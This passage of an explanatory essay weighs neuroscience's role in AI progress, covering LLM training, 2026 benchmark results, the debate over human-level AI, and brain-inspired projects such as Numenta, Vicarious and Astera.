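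Experience replay has a similar history. A program stores its experiences and later trains on them again in random order. DeepMind used this in a program that learned to play Atari video games. Hassabis and colleagues say replay was "directly inspired" by theories of memory in which the hippocampus records events quickly and replays them during rest, so that the cortex can learn from them slowly. DeepMind's team may well have had the hippocampus in mind when it adopted the method, but the theory Hassabis and colleagues cite was published in 1995. Lin (1992) had already tested experience replay as one of three ways to speed up learning, in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*.

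People also disagree about whether attention, the mechanism at the centre of today's language models, came from neuroscience. *NeuroAI and Beyond* traces it to the principle that the cortex concentrates on the inputs that matter. The 2026 paper on counterfactual reasoning says that nobody derived it from brain circuits. The name comes from psychology, but the form that led to language models was a solution to an engineering problem. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced it in 2014 for translation, because earlier networks had to squeeze a whole sentence into one fixed list of numbers, which worked badly for long sentences.

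Gershman concludes that ideas mostly flowed from engineering to neuroscience. In *Inspired, but not mimicking*, the computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou similarly says that researchers can get "directional inspirations" from the brain about what to try, but usually need mathematics and engineering to make it work. The details of the history support both, although it is hard to imagine modern AI without the idea of a network of simple units. None of these borrowed ideas required a model of a brain. Most came from a few experiments on single cells or animal behaviour, and engineers kept only the part they could use.

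### Sutton's argument for general methods

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) gives another explanation for AI's progress. He argues that computing gets cheaper so fast that methods able to use more of it eventually beat methods that depend on human knowledge of a problem. He names two methods, search and learning, that seem to keep improving with more computing power.

His first example is chess, where many researchers had tried to program what people know about the game, but in 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching through enormous numbers of moves. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Each time, the built-in knowledge helped at first and later slowed progress.

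Sutton's essay objected to building "how we think we think" into AI systems, such as a chess player's account of strategy. He did not object to learning from brains, although people sometimes use the essay to argue against it. He accepted convolution, which came partly from studies of cats, and his own best-known work drew on animal learning. He wanted engineers to build in only the methods by which a mind discovers things, not what it has discovered. An exact copy of an adult brain would contain both. Nobody knows what the brain's learning rules are, but copying only those would fit his advice quite well.

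Sutton chose examples that suit his argument. Computing power is not enough without a method that can use it. In the 1960s, nobody had a good rule for training the perceptron's hidden units, so a faster machine would not have helped. Brain modellers had much cheaper computing than their predecessors, but their brain-sized networks performed no intellectual tasks. More computing power improves a network that is learning a task, but it only makes a simulation that is not learning one larger, faster or more detailed.

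### How engineers train a large language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Engineers start with random weights and an enormous collection of writing, which a program divides into tokens (words or pieces of words). Training then repeats four steps:

1. The network takes in a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability.
2. The program looks up the token that actually came next and calculates a penalty, −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the network gave to that token. If *p* was 0.2, the penalty is 1.61.
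3. Backpropagation works out how each weight contributed to the penalty.
4. The program changes every weight slightly to reduce it. If *p* rises to 0.25, the penalty falls to 1.39.

Most of these models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017 that relies on attention. For each token, the network calculates how relevant the earlier tokens are and combines their information, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. In "Maria gave Tom her keys because he was late", the network can give "Tom" a large weight when it processes "he".

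Predicting text well requires a good deal of knowledge, such as some chemistry to continue a chemistry textbook or some programming to continue a computer program. Engineers then train the model further on examples of good answers, and use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people prefer or that a program verifies as correct, such as solutions to mathematical problems. After that they usually stop changing the weights and release the model.

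None of this makes the network a model of a brain. Its units do not correspond to particular neurons, and its connections do not come from a connectome. According to *NeuroAI and Beyond*, the brain has at least as many feedback connections, from higher areas of the cortex to lower ones, as forward connections, whereas a transformer passes each token through its layers in one direction. A transformer also has no spikes, hormones or neuromodulators. Language models can predict some brain activity, but researchers found this only after engineers had built the models.

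The models got most of their abilities from human writing. Billions of people had already produced a huge record of facts, arguments and worked solutions, and learning the patterns in that record turned out to be far easier than copying a brain.

### How close the results are to human level

Three organisations publish useful measures. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that a model can complete half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematical problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level.

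| Measure | Earlier result | Recent result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, released in March 2023) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (best model at launch, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (best model at launch, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The METR figures come from its *Time Horizon 1.1* and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (both 2026). METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation also reports that Astra scored 99.9% using memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation considers 62.7% the fair score for comparison with other models, and it does not claim that Astra has human-level general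 intelligence. The FrontierMath results appear in QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch corrected the problem set between the two scores, so they are not exactly comparable.

Some people think AI has already reached human level. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued this in *Nature* in February 2026, on the grounds that current systems show the breadth and depth of ability that people normally accept as general intelligence in one another. Others think it is close. According to The Decoder, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Claude, estimated about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement.

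LeCun, whose 1989 network helped to establish convolution, disagrees. He calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, disputed in September 2026 that Astra qualifies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert on its panel expects artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. But the institute set a very high standard, requiring the system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

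This dispute is partly about the definition of human-level AI. If it means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do, high scores on problems with checkable answers are not enough. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't settle the matter, and stronger models have appeared since.

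### The case for NeuroAI

In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) called for large investments in research that uses neuroscience to improve AI. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. For example, an artificial beaver would have to build a dam. The paper appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2023 with 27 authors, including LeCun and Jeff Hawkins, who founded Numenta.

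They reasoned that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is recent and depends on them. They concluded that most of the work of building general AI would be in matching animals' abilities, and that the remaining step to human level would be much smaller.

Since then, AI has advanced in nearly the opposite order. Systems have solved research-level mathematics problems but still can't do what a beaver does. The claim about physical skill has held up much better. *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a paper by Anthony Zador and others that came out of a 2025 workshop, notes that AI can pass the bar exam but can't clear a dinner table and wash the dishes. This gap is serious for robotics but matters less for human-level AI if that means doing intellectual work.

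Critics of NeuroAI often say that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. Zador and colleagues reply that aviation's pioneers did study birds, and that planes were never meant to match them. Engineers who wanted a machine that could fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would have good reason to study birds. This reply is good when the goal is to move like an animal, but less convincing for a task such as proving a theorem, where anyone can check the result and the machine need not work like a person.

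*NeuroAI and Beyond* also points to energy efficiency, learning from few examples, and lifelong learning. Brains are still better at all three, though sometimes by less than people claim.

The report puts the electricity needed to train a leading language model at about 50 gigawatt-hours. At 20 watts, a brain would take about 285,000 years to use that much. Zador and colleagues put the figure for GPT-3, released in 2020, at just over 1 gigawatt-hour, so the gap in training has grown. But developers train a model once and then run it for millions of people. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text question to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in about 43 seconds. If a person spent ten minutes writing the same answer, their brain alone would use about 3.3 watt-hours. Google's figure excludes training and does not represent an agent that works for hours,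 but it shows that AI does not always use more energy than a brain for the same piece of work.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* attributes part of AI's energy use to networks that use all their weights at every step, but many recent models use only some of them. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them, or about 3%, for each token. Computers that work more like brains may save much more energy. That would make AI cheaper, but high energy use does not prevent a machine from reaching human level.

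The gap in data is larger. Alibaba's Qwen team trained its 2025 model Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens. Researchers who study language learning estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Allowing for the difference between tokens and words, Qwen3 was trained on more than 250,000 times as much language. But a child also learns by seeing and touching, and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped, so the comparison exaggerates the brain's advantage as a learner.

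A trained model can also learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, without any change to its weights. ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to this, because the model has to work out the rules of each game for itself. The best score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months, which is strong evidence that such systems can learn from limited experience. But they need far more data than a person does before they can do this.

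Continual learning is the most convincing of the three, because released models mostly lack this ability. A doctor learns from every patient, but a model's weights normally stay the same until its developers train it again. If they train it on a new task alone, it may lose some of its old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Engineers work around this by letting models look things up, keep notes and read much longer texts. *NeuroAI and Beyond* objects that these methods "simulate memory without implementing learning". METR's results suggest that these workarounds are enough for many tasks that take a person hours, but they may not be enough for a job that takes months of experience to learn.

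Neuroscience has already supplied some ideas here. Experiments on mice suggest that the brain protects old skills by making certain strengthened synapses harder to change. In 2017 DeepMind researchers used this idea in a method called elastic weight consolidation, which estimates how much each weight matters for an old task, then penalises changes to the important ones while the network learns a new task. In 2025 Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google described a network called Hope, whose parts learn at different speeds, and compared it to the brain's mixture of fast and slow changes. Hope beat standard transformers on several language tests, but only in models far smaller than the leading ones.

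So it makes sense to keep looking to the brain for ideas about learning. But this is a weak argument for modelling a whole brain, since both methods came from general findings about how synapses change. *NeuroAI and Beyond* does include brain models in its plans. It calls a coarse model of a mouse brain feasible within five years and lists a working model of the human brain among its twenty-year goals.

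### Groups still taking the brain-inspired route

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot pocket computer, founded Numenta in 2005 to work out how the cortex learns and to build machines on the same principles. According to his Thousand Brains theory, the cortex consists of many thousands of similar columns, each of which learns its own models of objects. When someone picks up a mug, each column combines what one patch of skin feels with that patch's position on the mug. The columns then in effect vote on what the object is.

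The Thousand Brains Project, which began at Numenta and is now a separate non-profit, has turned the theory into open-source software called Monty. In 2025 Niels Leadholm and colleagues reported tests on 77 simulated household objects. Monty learned to recognise the objects and their orientation from relatively few views, and it could learn new objects without forgetting old ones. This is evidence that the approach helps with learning from little data and with continual learning. But recognising household objects is far from intellectual work, and the team has not shown that the method extends to language or mathematics.

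Dileep George, another of Numenta's founders, left to start Vicarious with Scott Phoenix in 2010. Vicarious became known for a program that could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters websites use to block bots. It borrowed several features of the visual cortex, including feedback from higher layers to lower ones. In a 2017 paper in *Science*, the team reported that the program could solve about two-thirds of the tests from one widely used system after training on far fewer images than rival networks needed. Vicarious later moved into industrial robots, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought it in 2022. The program showed that ideas from the brain can reduce the training data needed for a narrow task, but Vicarious did not turn it into a general system.

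Japan's Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit founded in 2015 and led by Hiroshi Yamakawa, uses the brain's layout as a plan for software. Its researchers list the brain's regions and the connections between them, propose a function for each region, and try to build a program that performs it. This avoids mapping every synapse, but it depends on guessing correctly what each region does. The initiative has published descriptions of several regions, held programming competitions and helped to produce prototypes of parts of the system, but it has not produced human-level AI.

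The largest recent commitment comes from the Astera Institute, a non-profit that the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb co-founded in 2020. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) promised more than $1 billion over ten years and put George in charge of AI research. He argued that the industry has concentrated on transformers and neglected alternatives that might learn continuously, plan further ahead and be easier to keep in line with human values.

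George will work with the neuroscientist Doris Tsao, who co-wrote the 2022 call for NeuroAI. Astera (2025) had already promised more than $600 million over ten years for her research, and without that research the AI team would have few new findings to use. Neither announcement makes clear whether the $1 billion includes that money. Tsao's team plans to record activity from large numbers of neurons, work out how the brain combines simple elements into perceptions, and then test their theory of this process by writing patterns of activity back into the brain.

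A billion dollars over ten years is about $100 million a year, while *NeuroAI and Beyond* puts the industry's AI spending at hundreds of billions a year. If Astera's systems lag behind the leading language models, the difference in money may be part of the reason. But neural networks attracted most of today's money only after they started to beat other methods on tests that people cared about, and brain-inspired systems have not yet done that on broad intellectual tasks.

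Astera's *Neuro-AI* page lists research questions, such as how an agent learns from experience and how planning arises, but no results yet. Astera says it will measure progress on tasks where people still do much better than the best AI. This is a sensible test, although the tasks may be hard to choose if the leading models keep improving as quickly as they did on ARC-AGI-3. Tsao's programme will publish its research only outside traditional journals, so other scientists will need its data and methods to judge whether it has worked.
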